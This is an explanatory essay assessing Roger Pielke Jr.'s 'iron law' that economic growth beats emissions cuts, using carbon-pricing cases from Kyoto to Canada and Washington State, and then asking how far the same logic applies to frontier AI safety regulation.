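# Pielke's iron law of climate policy and its analogue for AI regulation

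## What Pielke claimed, and the arithmetic behind it

The iron law of climate policy holds that when policies for economic growth conflict with policies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, growth wins. The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. proposed it in his 2010 book *The Climate Fix*. A parallel claim about artificial intelligence holds that safety rules give way when they conflict with growth or competition. Both are rules of thumb, though Pielke has at times written as if his were a law of physics. Testing either one requires first knowing which outcomes it rules out.

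In 2010 Pielke was a professor of environmental studies at the University of Colorado. He accepted that carbon dioxide from human activity changes the climate and wanted emissions to fall, but he objected to how governments were trying to cut them. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the countries that ratified promised to bring their emissions an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels by 2012, according to the University of Colorado's *A new take on the climate fix*. The favored tool for meeting such targets was cap-and-trade, in which a government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets firms buy and sell them. Because the permits are scarce, they cost money, and this creates a carbon price, or charge on emissions. A tax imposes that charge directly. Both work by making fossil energy more expensive. By the time the book appeared, the Copenhagen summit of December 2009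 had ended in a weak deal and a cap-and-trade bill had failed in the US Senate.

Pielke also thought that emissions were the wrong thing to target. The last chapter of the book, which he reposted as *The Climate Fix Book Club, Chapter 9 & Full Book*, opens with a parable in which governments try to lengthen human life by capping the number of deaths and trading death permits. He argued that lifespans rose because people worked on particular diseases, and that emissions will likewise fall when governments work on energy technology.

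### How strong a law?

Pielke wrote in 2010 that when "policies focused on economic growth confront policies focused on emissions reductions ..." He repeated the sentence in a 2022 blog post, *The Iron Law of Climate Policy*, where he also called the law "immutable". His favorite example in the post is Steven Chu, who said in 2008 that tackling climate change required gasoline at $9 or $10 a gallon. Chu, by then President Obama's energy secretary, told the Senate in 2012 that he no longer held that view.

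Taken literally, "every time" is a very exposed claim, since one clear counterexample would sink it. Chapter 9 is more careful. There the law holds "for the foreseeable future", which makes it a forecast that could expire. Elsewhere Pielke treats it as advice to people who design policies. The 2022 post describes the law as a way of drawing attention to "boundary conditions", and Pielke (2026), in *Understanding the 'Iron Law' of Climate Policy*, again calls it a boundary condition, one that applies when politicians "force a choice" between growth and emissions. (The same article declares the law as real as the physics of energy, so the stronger version never quite goes away.)

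Pielke also changes what the law rules out. In chapter 9 it is "a willful contraction of economic activity", which hardly any government has proposed. In the 2022 post it is any substantial increase in the cost of energy. A carbon price can raise electricity bills while barely affecting GDP, and people may still revolt against the higher bills. The claim about energy costs is the bolder of the two and the one worth testing, but "substantial" is vague. Pielke acknowledges that more than 70 carbon-pricing schemes exist. He counts them as consistent with the law because richer places with less carbon-heavy energy adopt them more readily, and because the prices stay modest. Unless somebody says in advance how high a modest price can go, every price that survives will count as modest and no evidence could refute the law.

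The iron law predicts that economic growth will win when it conflicts with emissions reduction. It doesn't imply that the two must conflict, and Pielke's whole program rests on the belief that good policy can avoid such a conflict. Chapter 2 of the book, reposted as *What We Know for Sure, But Just Ain't So*, lists "We must trade off the economy for the environment" among three pieces of conventional wisdom that he considers plain wrong. *Want to fix the climate?* (Lyons 2010), an interview with Pielke, repeats a common misreading when it gives the law as the view that "in order to reduce emissions, you also need to reduce economic growth".

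### The Kaya identity

The arithmetic comes from an equation that bears the name of the Japanese scientist Yoichi Kaya:

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO₂ ÷ energy)

The terms are population, income per person, the energy used per dollar of output (energy intensity), and the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy (carbon intensity). As Gilligan (2018) points out in *Dangerous Assumptions Revisited*, there is nothing magic about the equation. Cancelling whatever appears on both top and bottom reduces it to "emissions equal emissions". It is useful for sorting the options. No decent government will try to shrink its population or make people poorer, so climate policy has to work on energy intensity and carbon intensity.

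The first two terms multiply to give GDP, and the last two give carbon dioxide per dollar of GDP. The decarbonization rate is the yearly percentage fall in carbon dioxide per dollar of GDP. Emissions therefore grow at roughly the economy's growth rate minus the decarbonization rate.

Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year while its carbon emissions per dollar of output fall by 2%. Next year's emissions will be 1.03 × 0.98, or about 1.01, times this year's, so they rise by about 1% even though the technology is getting cleaner. Now suppose a government wants to halve emissions in 25 years. They must fall by about 2.7% a year, since 0.973²⁵ is about one half. If growth stays at 3%, emissions per dollar must be multiplied each year by 0.973 ÷ 1.03, or about 0.944, which is a decarbonization rate of about 5.6%.

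| Goal, with the economy growing 3% a year | Decarbonization rate needed |
|---|---|
| Emissions rise about 1% a year | 2% |
| Emissions stay level | 2.9% |
| Emissions halve in 25 years | 5.6% |
| Emissions fall 80% in 25 years | 9.0% |

The world is near the top of that table. In *The Paris Delusion*, Pielke (2025) put global decarbonization at about 2% a year, with no acceleration after the Paris Agreement of 2015, and wrote that no country had ever sustained a rate close to 8%. Estimates vary with the years and data used (Gilligan got 1.2% for 2005 to 2016), but none is near 5.6%.

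So the task is hard, but the identity contains no political assumptions. That decarbonization must more than double implies that growth will win only if speeding up decarbonization costs a lot and voters refuse to bear the cost.

### Did Kyoto make a difference?

Pielke used the same arithmetic to judge climate policies by whether decarbonization sped up after governments adopted them. By that test the Kyoto Protocol had no effect, since he put the European Union's decarbonization rate at 1.35% a year in the nine years before the protocol and 1.36% in the nine years after it. Steven Hayward quoted this passage of the book in *Warm and Fuzzy*, his review for the Washington Examiner. Pielke (2013) made a similar case against the EU's cap-and-trade market, the emissions trading scheme (ETS), in *No, Europe's ETS definitely doesn't work*. He noted that the United States, which had no national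 carbon market, had cut its emissions by 6.4% since 2000, the same as the EU.

The before-and-after comparison depends on which years it covers. The years leading up to Kyoto included the restructuring of East German industry after reunification, which the European Environment Agency (EEA) lists among the main reasons for Germany's falling emissions. That would have raised the earlier rate of decarbonization without any climate policy, so an equal rate afterwards could conceal some effect of the treaty. The later period is also a problem, because nine years from 1997 ends around 2006, while the treaty's targets applied to 2008 through 2012. In those years the emissions of the fifteen older EU members averaged 11.8% below their base year, though a deep recession helped. The United States is not a clean comparison for that period either, because cheap shale gas was replacing coal in its power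 stations. Gilligan found a related weakness in a 2008 paper that Pielke wrote with Tom Wigley and Christopher Green. It measured global trends from 2000 to 2005, when China's coal-fired boom had briefly reversed a long decline in carbon emissions per dollar of output.

Still, the low opinion of Kyoto does not depend on Pielke's numbers. David Victor, a political scientist who favors strong climate policy, told Brookings (2022) that the treaty had "almost no impact on behavior". He blames its design, which set central targets and timetables that nobody could know were feasible. If the treaty failed through bad design, it is weak evidence for the iron law, because we learn little from its failure about what happens when a well-designed policy conflicts with economic growth.

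Some countries have also decarbonized faster than the EU did in those years. *Carbon emissions* (Wilson 2019) describes 18 of them, mostly in Europe, whose emissions from fossil fuels fell by an average of 2.2% a year between 2005 and 2015. Their economies grew by about 1% a year, which implies a decarbonization rate of roughly 3.2%. At 3% growth, the same rate would have left emissions about level. Wilson was part of the team, led by Corinne Le Quéré, that studied these countries. According to *Can Europe green its growth* (Cuny and Parrique 2024), the team attributed 47% of the cuts to a smaller share of fossil fuels and 36% to lower energy use, and thought slower economic growth could explain part of the drop in energy use.

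### Pielke's remedy

If expensive energy is politically impossible and emissions still have to fall, clean energy has to become cheap. Pielke and thirteen co-authors proposed a way to do this in *The Hartwell Paper* (2010). A government would levy a low carbon tax, earmark the revenue for research, demonstration and early deployment of clean technologies, and raise the tax slowly. The funding would continue until clean energy was cheaper than fossil fuels without permanent subsidies. People would then switch to save money, and the conflict the iron law describes would no longer arise.

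Pielke had in mind a tax of about $5 per metric ton of carbon dioxide. It would add four or five cents to a gallon of gasoline, too little to change how anyone drives, but he meant it only to raise money, some $30 billion a year in the United States. An orthodox carbon tax is supposed to match the damage that emissions do, and The Hartwell Paper doubts that anyone can calculate that figure. It also doubts that a high carbon price would produce the missing technologies, because firms cannot easily patent basic research and so have little reason to pay for it.

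Their emphasis on energy supply follows from the Kaya terms. If the world triples its energy use by 2050 while halving its emissions, carbon per unit of energy has to fall by 83% (the paper prints 87%, apparently a slip). If energy use only doubles, it still has to fall by 75%. Greater efficiency gives the world more time, but in either case it needs an almost carbon-free energy supply.

In 2011 a reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applied the law to Pielke's own proposal, objecting that governments that will not accept costly emissions controls are also unlikely to impose multi-billion-dollar taxes to fund new spending programs. The objection has some force, at least in the United States. But India had just introduced a levy of 50 rupees (about a dollar) on each ton of coal to pay for clean-energy research, so a small earmarked tax was possible. Pielke's case is weaker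 on whether a tax that small would produce enough innovation soon enough, and the reviewer fairly complained that he had said little about how governments would pick worthwhile projects.

### Krugman's objection

In June 2014, after a Chinese academic suggested that China cap its emissions, Pielke applied the arithmetic to carbon caps in a letter to the *Financial Times*. He wrote that a cap commits a government either to stop economic growth or to produce innovation on a fixed schedule. Since no government will stop growth and none can order innovation on schedule, he concluded, "there is in practice no such thing as a carbon cap".

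The economist Paul Krugman thought this was nonsense. In *Saving the Planet Won't Kill the Economy*, he replied that emissions depend on choices as well as on technology and the size of the economy, and that incentives alter choices. With existing technology, people can drive smaller cars or take the bus, builders can insulate, and utilities can replace coal with gas, nuclear or wind. Krugman conceded that these changes cost something, but said that a 30% cut in emissions would not require anything like a 30% cut in GDP. The economist Arnold Kling made the point more exactly, arguing that Pielke is right only if output needs carbon in a fixed proportion, as a recipe needs eggs. If producers can substitute labor, capital or other fuels, carbon per dollar of output can fall with existing knowledge.

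Krugman went too far in accusing Pielke of calling emissions limits "logically impossible". The letter had named a way to achieve them, as Pielke (2014) heatedly pointed out in *Clueless Krugman*. The stronger part of his reply was about speed. For China in 2011, he took growth of 11.1% and subtracted improvements of 0.6% and 2.4% in the two intensities, which gave a rise in emissions of 8.1% (the recorded rise was just under 9%). Holding emissions level would have meant roughly tripling the pace of decarbonization, and he argued that a carbon price high enough to do that would itself slow growth. He didn't estimate that price, and Krugman didn't estimate how fast substitution could go. Grist's *Hey, Paul Krugman, here's the real argument about climate change* criticized the same weakness from the environmentalist side, arguing that cutting emissions while growing is plainly possible and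 that the dispute is over cutting them "enough, fast enough".

Britain is a good test because Pielke took a position on it early. Its Climate Change Act of 2008 amounts to an economy-wide cap. CCCEP's *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (2018) explains that Parliament legislates five-year carbon budgets, starting at 25% below 1990 levels and tightening from there. In 2009 Pielke calculated that meeting the targets required decarbonization of more than 4% or 5% a year and an effort comparable to building about 30 nuclear plants in six years. He concluded that this was not a realistic option, according to *British Climate Act 'failed before it started'* (2009). Yet his own later figures, in AEI's *What countries have decarbonized the fastest*, show that British emissions fell by about 40% between 2007 and 2022. That is 3.3% a year, and adding economic growth of around 1% a year gives a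 decarbonization rate of a little over 4%.

How much of this the Act caused is uncertain, and Pielke is right that Britain's sluggish economy made it easier. But he also claimed, and repeated in *Chinese Government Settles Pielke vs. Krugman*, that caps "have not led to emissions reductions or even limitations anywhere". Britain, a large economy, has now had a legal cap for years while its emissions fell steeply and its output grew. The claim that carbon caps cannot exist in practice is wrong because, as Krugman argued, carbon per dollar depends on choices as well as on inventions.

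Krugman never addressed the political claim, so it still stands. He granted that the cleaner choices would "reduce real income to some extent". The iron law is about whether voters will accept that loss. Pielke thinks they mostly won't, because support in polls falls as the monthly cost rises.

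## How voters' resistance to costs limits climate policy

The political half of the iron law depends on a sequence. A government adopts a policy that raises a price people notice, usually for gasoline or electricity. Voters blame the government, an opposition party campaigns on the price, and the government either drops the policy or loses office to a party that will. The sequence can stop at any point. People may overlook the cost or think they are getting something worthwhile for it, and sometimes even an angry majority cannot meet the requirements for repealing a law.

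### What people say they would pay

Pielke and Teixeira (2025) looked for the start of this sequence among American voters in *The Science vs. the Narrative vs. the Voters*. The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,093 registered voters for them in September 2024. Respondents said how they would vote on a hypothetical ballot proposal to add a fee to their household's monthly electricity bill to combat climate change.

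| Monthly fee | Would vote for | Would vote against |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 47% | 43% |
| $20 | 26% | 60% |
| $40 | 19% | 69% |
| $75 | 15% | 72% |
| $100 | 11% | 77% |

The first row shows that 43% would vote against a fee of a dollar a month, a trivial amount for almost any household with an electricity bill. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy institute, similarly found that more than half of Americans were unwilling to pay any monthly carbon fee. These answers reflect more than sensitivity to cost, since many of these people presumably object to the fee itself, because they doubt that the problem is serious or don't trust the government with the money.

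Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, showed each of 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States four pairs of imaginary climate treaties and asked them to pick one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied the treaties' features, including how many countries took part, the penalties for cheating, and the monthly cost to an average household, which ran from 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP. They could therefore estimate the effect of cost separately from that of the other features. When cost rose from 1% to 2% of GDP, support fell by 20 percentage points, according to Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023), in *Public Opinion Foundations of the Clean Energy Transition*.

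The drop is less bad for climate policy than it sounds. The experiment covered large sums, since one percent of GDP was then a little over $100 a month for an American household. People also had to pick one treaty from each pair, so the drop shows how much more often a costly treaty lost to its rival, not that a fifth of the public turned against climate action. Among Americans, each extra $10 a month took 1.7 points off a treaty's support. In Pielke and Teixeira's poll, support falls by 21 points over the first $20 and by another 15 points over the next $80. The slope after $20 is nearly the same as in the experiment.

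Other features of a treaty could make up for its cost. Jordan (2013) reported in *A new approach to making climate treaties work* that raising the number of participating countries from 20 to 80 added about 15 points of support, enough to offset an extra cost of roughly 0.75% of GDP. Bechtel later found a similar but smaller effect for carbon prices. In an experiment summarized by ECONtribute, a German research cluster, raising the monthly cost to German households from €39 to €77 cut support by seven points, but by only about five if other industrialized countries also imposed high costs.

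Economists have also tried to estimate a ceiling on carbon prices from willingness to pay. Jenkins (2014), then a doctoral student at MIT, reviewed American surveys and concluded that households would pay between $80 and $200 a year to combat climate change. The lower figure is consistent with a survey of 2,034 adults by Kotchen, Boyle and Leiserowitz, *Policy Instrument Choice and Benefit Estimates for Climate Change Policy*, which found an average of $79 to $89. Jenkins divided his range by a household's yearly emissions, which average about 34 metric tons and vary from 25 to 48 by state. The Breakthrough Institute's *Real-World Barriers to Carbon Pricing* presents his conclusion that opposition would mount quickly once a carbon price entered the range of $2 to $8 a ton. At the time, estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide ranged from $15 to $150. Jenkins offered the ceiling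 for the United States only.

A much larger survey, by Peter Andre and three co-authors, found more willingness to pay. Of nearly 130,000 people surveyed in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'* (Evans, 2024), which includes an interview with the team, gives the figure as 62% even in the richest fifth of countries. For an American household with an income of $80,000, 1% is about $67 a month, but Pielke and Teixeira found that only 15% of voters would accept a fee of $75.

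Some of that gap must come from the questions. Promising 1% of one's income to a good cause costs nothing when nobody will collect it, and survey respondents don't hear an opposition party call it a tax. This is the usual reason for distrusting stated willingness to pay, and it suggests that the true figure is lower. Andre's team also warned against reading their result as support for any particular policy.

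But surveys can also understate the costs people will accept. Pielke and Teixeira asked about a fee without saying what it would achieve or whether anyone else would pay. Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that support depended on whether people thought a policy would cut emissions, whether it would hurt the poor, and whether their own household would lose. Explaining those points raised support substantially in many countries. Andre's respondents also badly underestimated how many of their fellow citizens would contribute, and people tend to give more when they expect others to. People also get used to costs, so someone who would vote against a new charge may not bother to vote against an existing one.

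### Australia and Canada

Australia followed the sequence almost exactly. Julia Gillard's Labor government legislated a carbon price in 2011 and began charging large emitters A$23 a ton in July 2012. Logg-Scarvell (2025), in *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada*, describes how the conservative leader Tony Abbott promised to "axe the tax", swore a "blood oath" to repeal it and said that it would wipe the steel town of Whyalla off the map, which did not happen. Another conservative warned that a leg of lamb would cost $100. The government had cut income taxes and helped poorer households with their energy bills, but it never clearly told voters that revenue from the carbon price was paying for this. Abbott won the 2013 election, and Parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014.

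The economy kept growing by about 2.5% a year while the carbon price was in force, so the campaign against it was not a response to a slump. Carbon regulation continued after the price ended. The conservatives kept the Safeguard Mechanism, which set emissions baselines for large industrial sites, but left it idle. After Labor returned to power in 2022, it tightened the baselines and made the scheme its main climate policy, this time without a nationwide backlash.

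Canada's government knew this history and tried to avoid repeating it. From 2019 it imposed a charge on consumers' fuel in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own, and returned most of the money to households. Large industrial emitters fell under a separate system. Many families got back more than they paid. Heatmap's *If Canada Won't Tax Gas to Cut Emissions, Who Will?* cites figures from the Parliamentary Budget Officer, Canada's fiscal watchdog, showing that Ontario households in the middle fifth of incomes gained an average of $117 in 2025.

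It didn't save the charge. Support for the carbon tax fell from 56% in 2021 to 45% in early 2025. Discontent jumped in 2022 as gasoline prices rose around the world, although a fixed charge per liter cannot explain a sudden rise in prices. Conservative voters underestimated the size of their rebates more than Liberals did. The Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre borrowed Abbott's slogan and built a campaign around it. In March 2025 Mark Carney, the new Liberal prime minister and a longtime advocate of carbon pricing, called the consumer charge "too divisive" and set it to zero from April 1, but kept the carbon price for industry. The Liberals won the April election, although Donald Trump's threats against Canada probably helped them more than cheaper gasoline did.

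Rebates were supposed to overcome the resistance to costs behind the iron law. Gazmararian and colleagues report that rebates raise support for carbon pricing in survey experiments, but they find little evidence that rebates did so in practice in Canada or Switzerland. Telling people which party backs the policy can erase the gain in support. Canadian drivers saw the price of gasoline several times a month, while the rebate arrived in their bank accounts quarterly and was easy to miss or attribute to something else.

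### Household bills or growth?

Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge and kept its industrial one, the opposite of what we would expect if conflict with economic growth defeated climate policy. The industrial price falls on steel, cement and oil businesses, which can move abroad, while most of the money from the consumer charge went back to households. The Parliamentary Budget Officer did estimate an economic loss of 0.6% from the tax, but Poilievre talked about the cost of filling a tank. Logg-Scarvell notes that most big businesses came to accept the industrial scheme, and that some argued for keeping it because they wanted to know what rules to plan for.

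The best statistical evidence also links stricter environmental policy to lower support for governments. *Are climate change policies politically costly?* (Furceri, Ganslmeier and Ostry, 2023) compared changes in an OECD index of environmental policy strictness with a yearly rating of government popularity in 30 countries from 2001 to 2015. It controlled for growth, unemployment, inflation and many other factors. A large tightening, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the index, went with a fall of about 10% in the popularity rating. In a smaller sample of elections, a tightening of that size reduced the governing coalition's vote share by more than 7 percentage points.

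The effect varied widely around that average. Emissions taxes and other market-based measures lost governments support, while emission limits and other rules generally didn't. Governments also lost support when fuel was expensive but not when it was cheap. In an earlier version of the study, Furceri and colleagues (2021) reported that the rate of economic growth made no significant difference. They suggest that taxes are less popular than limits because people can see a tax at the gas pump but seldom trace a higher price to an emission limit. Rules on diesel were an exception that fits this explanation well, since they did lose governments support, perhaps because drivers notice when a city bans their cars.

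Kotchen's survey supplies a useful check. When its authors told people what a climate policy would cost, average willingness to pay was about the same for a carbon tax, a cap-and-trade program and a regulation. So people may have no special dislike of taxes. Regulations may do better in practice because nobody prints their cost on a receipt. (Economists generally think that regulations cost more for each ton they save, so voters may be choosing the more expensive option because they can't see it.)

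The popularity rating is a coarse four-point scale, so the analysis could have missed a small effect. Governments also choose when to act, and popular ones may take more risks. To address this, the team predicted when governments would tighten policy using worldwide floods combined with the length of each country's coastline, and got an effect more than three times as large. But floods can damage a government's standing directly. The team tested for this and found no sign of it, though I would put more weight on the pattern across policies than on the size of any one estimate.

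Pielke has moved some way toward this view. In the 2026 article, he notes that Americans spent about 3.8% of GDP on energy in 2024, against more than 12% in the early 1980s. He argues that political reactions depend on whether energy costs are rising or falling and on who bears them, so a rise to 5% would cause trouble even though 5% is low by past standards. This is a sensible claim about household bills, but it is narrower than the claim that economic growth always wins when it conflicts with cutting emissions.

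Resistance to climate policy also depends on factors other than cost. Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues (2025) compared backlash against carbon pricing in Canada, France and Mexico in *Reactions to policy action*, and argue that backlash arises when a policy clashes badly with economic, cultural or practical conditions. In France, the Yellow Vest protests of 2018 began over fuel taxes and grew into a revolt against President Macron. The government canceled the next increase in the carbon tax but kept the existing rate of €44.60 a ton.

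### Carbon prices that lasted

The European Union's emissions trading system has run since 2005. Pielke said in 2013 that it didn't work, when permits cost only about €5. The EU then tightened the cap, the price approached €100 in early 2023, and the system survived the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By 2024 emissions from the power stations and factories it covers had fallen to about half their 2005 level, though subsidies for renewable energy and the decline of some heavy industry account for part of the fall.

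Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans (2023) isolated the system's effect by matching regulated plants with similar unregulated ones. They found that it cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012, with no measurable harm to firms' profits or employment. Permits were fairly cheap in those years and firms got many free, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of an €80 price. But it does show that a carbon price can cut emissions without the loss of output that would make the iron law apply.

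The EU price has also been hard to see, because it reaches households through their electricity bills, mixed in with the cost of fuel. It has been hard to repeal because abolishing it would take a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and a large majority of governments. Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026), in *Institutions and Climate Change*, argue more generally that veto points can block a climate policy before it is adopted and protect it afterwards. Australia's price had no such protection once Abbott could assemble a majority.

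Washington State is a harder case for Pielke, because voters there decided directly whether to keep a carbon price. They had rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018, but the legislature still passed a cap-and-trade law in 2021. The market opened in 2023, and for part of that year the state's gasoline was the most expensive in the country. Opponents blamed the law for high fuel prices and put repeal on the ballot in November 2024. About 62% of voters chose to keep the law, on the same day Trump won the presidency. Permits had sold for about $30 a ton that September, nearly four times the top of Jenkins's range.

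Supporters of the law had more money for advertising, and they could point to the transit and other projects it paid for. The state had also just credited $200 to many households' electricity accounts. Even so, the law survived after its visible price had led to blame and then to an opposition campaign. The two earlier defeats suggest that supporters benefited from defending an existing law.

### The American subsidy cuts

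The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was an attempt to get around voters' dislike of costs by offering tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars and home improvements, without putting a price on carbon. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (2025) found that 75% of people surveyed across 66 countries strongly supported using more sustainable energy, while 29% strongly supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Gazmararian and colleagues (2023) thought that the law's focus on benefits had helped it pass. Republican voters in one poll were less likely than others to expect their party to reverse the law.

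In July 2025 a Republican Congress reversed much of the Inflation Reduction Act. The new law ended the $7,500 credit for electric cars that September and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects. The iron law doesn't predict this, because the credits had made clean energy cheaper and removing them was likely to raise electricity prices. A defender could reply that subsidies cost taxpayers money, which Congress wanted for tax cuts. But if any policy with a budget counts as a conflict with growth, the iron law covers nearly everything governments do. Party control is a simpler explanation, since no Republican had voted for the act. The reversal is also a problem for Pielke's remedy, which relies on years of public spending to make clean energy cheap.

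### What would count as a counterexample

The iron law's claim that economic growth wins "every time" is false if taken literally. A counterexample needs a substantial carbon price that reaches households and survives a serious attempt to remove it. Washington's price meets this test if $30 a ton counts as substantial. Sweden's meets it more easily. The country has taxed carbon since 1991, and its rate for motor fuel now exceeds $100 a ton. Its economy has grown while its emissions have fallen.

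Pielke replies that carbon prices survive in rich places that don't depend much on carbon, and that they do so by staying modest. Sweden and Washington are both rich and get most of their electricity from low-carbon sources. The same is true of Canada, but it dropped its consumer charge. Poland was among the poorer members of the EU and for most of the past two decades got more than two-thirds of its electricity from coal, yet it has stayed in the EU carbon market because leaving would mean breaking with EU law. Wealth and clean power probably help carbon prices survive, but they don't predict very well which ones will, and the institutions that Campos and colleagues describe seem to matter at least as much.

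The word "modest" remains a problem, because any carbon price that survives, even Sweden's, can be called modest unless someone sets a limit beforehand. Jenkins did set a figure in advance, and Washington's voters accepted a higher cost. Partial retreats are also open to interpretation. Canada dropped its consumer charge but kept its industrial price, so Pielke can cite the repeal as evidence for the law while a critic cites the remaining price as evidence against it.

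The EU's planned second carbon market will be a better test, because it covers motor fuel and home heating, where the cost will be much more visible, and includes poor and coal-dependent countries as well as rich ones. In late 2025 EU governments and lawmakers agreed to delay its start from 2027 to 2028, as Pielke would expect. The law also provides for releasing extra permits if the price rises above roughly €45 a ton. If drivers in Poland and Bulgaria are nonetheless paying €50 a ton or more in the mid-2030s, it will be very hard to defend the claim that voters won't accept a substantial rise in energy costs. If governments have abandoned the market or held the price near zero, Pielke will have been right about the kind of policy that matters most to his argument.

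## Which parts of the mechanism carry over to AI regulation

The AI analogue of the iron law is the claim that when AI safety rules conflict with growth or competition, the rules give way. It has no single author. Pielke's law is about energy, and the people who come nearest to extending it to AI argue for parts of the analogue without naming him. The closest is Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) concludes from Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris that "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not." He expects nations to treat any treaty restraining frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) the same way. He limits this claim to the development of such models, and thinks governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine.

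### Who pays

A carbon price affects everyone who drives or heats a home, while a safety rule for frontier AI falls first on a handful of companies, which may have to test a model before releasing it, tighten their security or remove a dangerous feature. A measure's safety cost, often called the alignment tax, is the money, time or capability a developer loses because of it. Customers may bear some of this cost through higher subscription prices or later releases, but they will never see it listed on a bill, which makes it even harder to notice than the EU's carbon price.

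So the sequence that ended Australia's carbon price would not start easily. Americans generally say in polls they would accept slower AI development in return for safer AI, and much of the visible anger is at AI itself. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of data center investment, and that more than a dozen states recently considered moratoria on building data centers. It predicts that mass job losses would lead voters to reward candidates who run against AI.

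That mood helps safety rules less than it seems to. Survey respondents can say yes to slower AI without giving anything up, much as they can promise 1% of their income to the climate. They also worry more about other things. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, cites a survey by the AI company Anthropic in which job loss topped the list of concerns at 64% and rogue AI came last at 27%. Koonin observes that Americans mostly resist data centers and particular uses of AI, and seldom question whether the country should keep building more capable models. Voters may have little reason to oppose a rule on testing those models, but they may not defend it either.

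Companies that pay for safety have much more reason to get involved than households do. A household won't organize over a few dollars a month, but a developer facing a long delay can hire lobbyists. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) follows the economist Mancur Olson in arguing that the weight of the interest groups on each side predicts policy better than opinion polls do. A group's weight depends on how many votes it can deliver, where those votes are, how sympathetic the public is, and how much money it has. The AI industry has enormous wealth but few employees and a wary public. Money alone can still bring influence, and Callander notes that the cryptocurrency industry became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. The AI industry may gain votes later, as doctors, farmers and programmers who depend on AI begin to object to limits on it.

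Companies sometimes accept rules that cost them money, as most of Canada's big emitters came to do. Callander also expects the first AI companies to lobby for standards that suit their own technology and hold back newcomers. A large developer that has already paid to comply with a rule may favor it.

### How much growth is at stake

In the first half of 2025, investment in computing equipment and software, much of it for AI, accounted for most of the growth in American GDP, although imports of the equipment offset part of the gain. A government that wants good growth figures therefore has a reason to leave the industry alone. But that reason applies much more to a ban on data centers than to a rule about testing models, which doesn't stop companies from building data centers.

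The later gains from using AI are harder to estimate. The economist Jason Furman, in another chapter with the main title *Regulating AI*, cites 2024 forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. AI has improved so much since then that the upper end looks more plausible than the lower.

Suppose that AI adds one percentage point to annual growth and that a safety rule delays every advance by two months. The economy would miss two months of the extra growth, so its output at any later date would be about 0.17% lower than without the rule. That is less than a third of the estimated 0.6% loss from Canada's carbon tax. The loss would be larger if AI caused much faster growth. At 20% a year, a two-month delay would lower GDP by about 3%. But most safety rules, unlike an indefinite pause, delay the gains from AI rather than cancel them, so they conflict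 with growth much less than the total value of AI would suggest.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an economy devoted to growth rewards competition, profit and speed at the expense of safety, and that governments should instead pursue human wellbeing within environmental limits. Pielke would probably agree with much of the argument but reject the proposal, because he is sure governments won't give up growth. The proposal also might not work, because countries that no longer pursued growth could still race each other for military advantage.

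Plenty of evidence shows that regulation can win out over economic growth. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, by the economic commentator James Pethokoukis, criticizes environmental reviews that stall power lines for clean energy, European privacy rules that reduce venture capital investment, and zoning that restricts housing in America's most productive regions. Some of these laws have lasted for decades after their costs became obvious. Few voters can trace those costs to the law responsible, and the people who benefit, such as existing homeowners, are often organized. The costs of an AI safety rule would also be hard for voters to trace, but the people it benefits may not be organized.

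Timing may matter as much as cost. Callander describes regulation of a new technology as a race between policymakers' learning and the industry's growing political power. Policymakers learn what harm a technology does mostly by watching people use it, so they have to let the industry grow before they know which rules to write. By then the industry may be strong enough to block those rules. Callander makes this argument in words and doesn't estimate how fast either side moves. One of his remedies is to give an independent agency authority over AI early, so that the industry would later need a large legislative majority to take that authority away. The same protection helped the EU's carbon market. If timing matters in this way, the AI analogue is less of a law, because whether a rule gives way would depend on when a government adopted it.

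### The argument from competition

The strategic case against safety rules starts with two evenly matched developers. One spends two months testing a new model while the other releases immediately, wins the customers and uses their money to train its next model. Each does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both tested. The same reasoning applies to countries. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations."

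Countries have a weaker motive to break a climate agreement than an AI agreement. A country that cuts emissions alone pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, but it doesn't usually become easier to defeat in a war. Koonin argues that a country that restrains its own AI may well become easier to defeat. However, many of the harms that AI rules prevent, such as fraud or a failed hospital system, would happen at home, so a country gets some benefit from regulating alone.

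How far behind a careful developer would fall depends partly on how fast AI is improving. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a human expert, runs the model on them, and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached as much as 27 hours.

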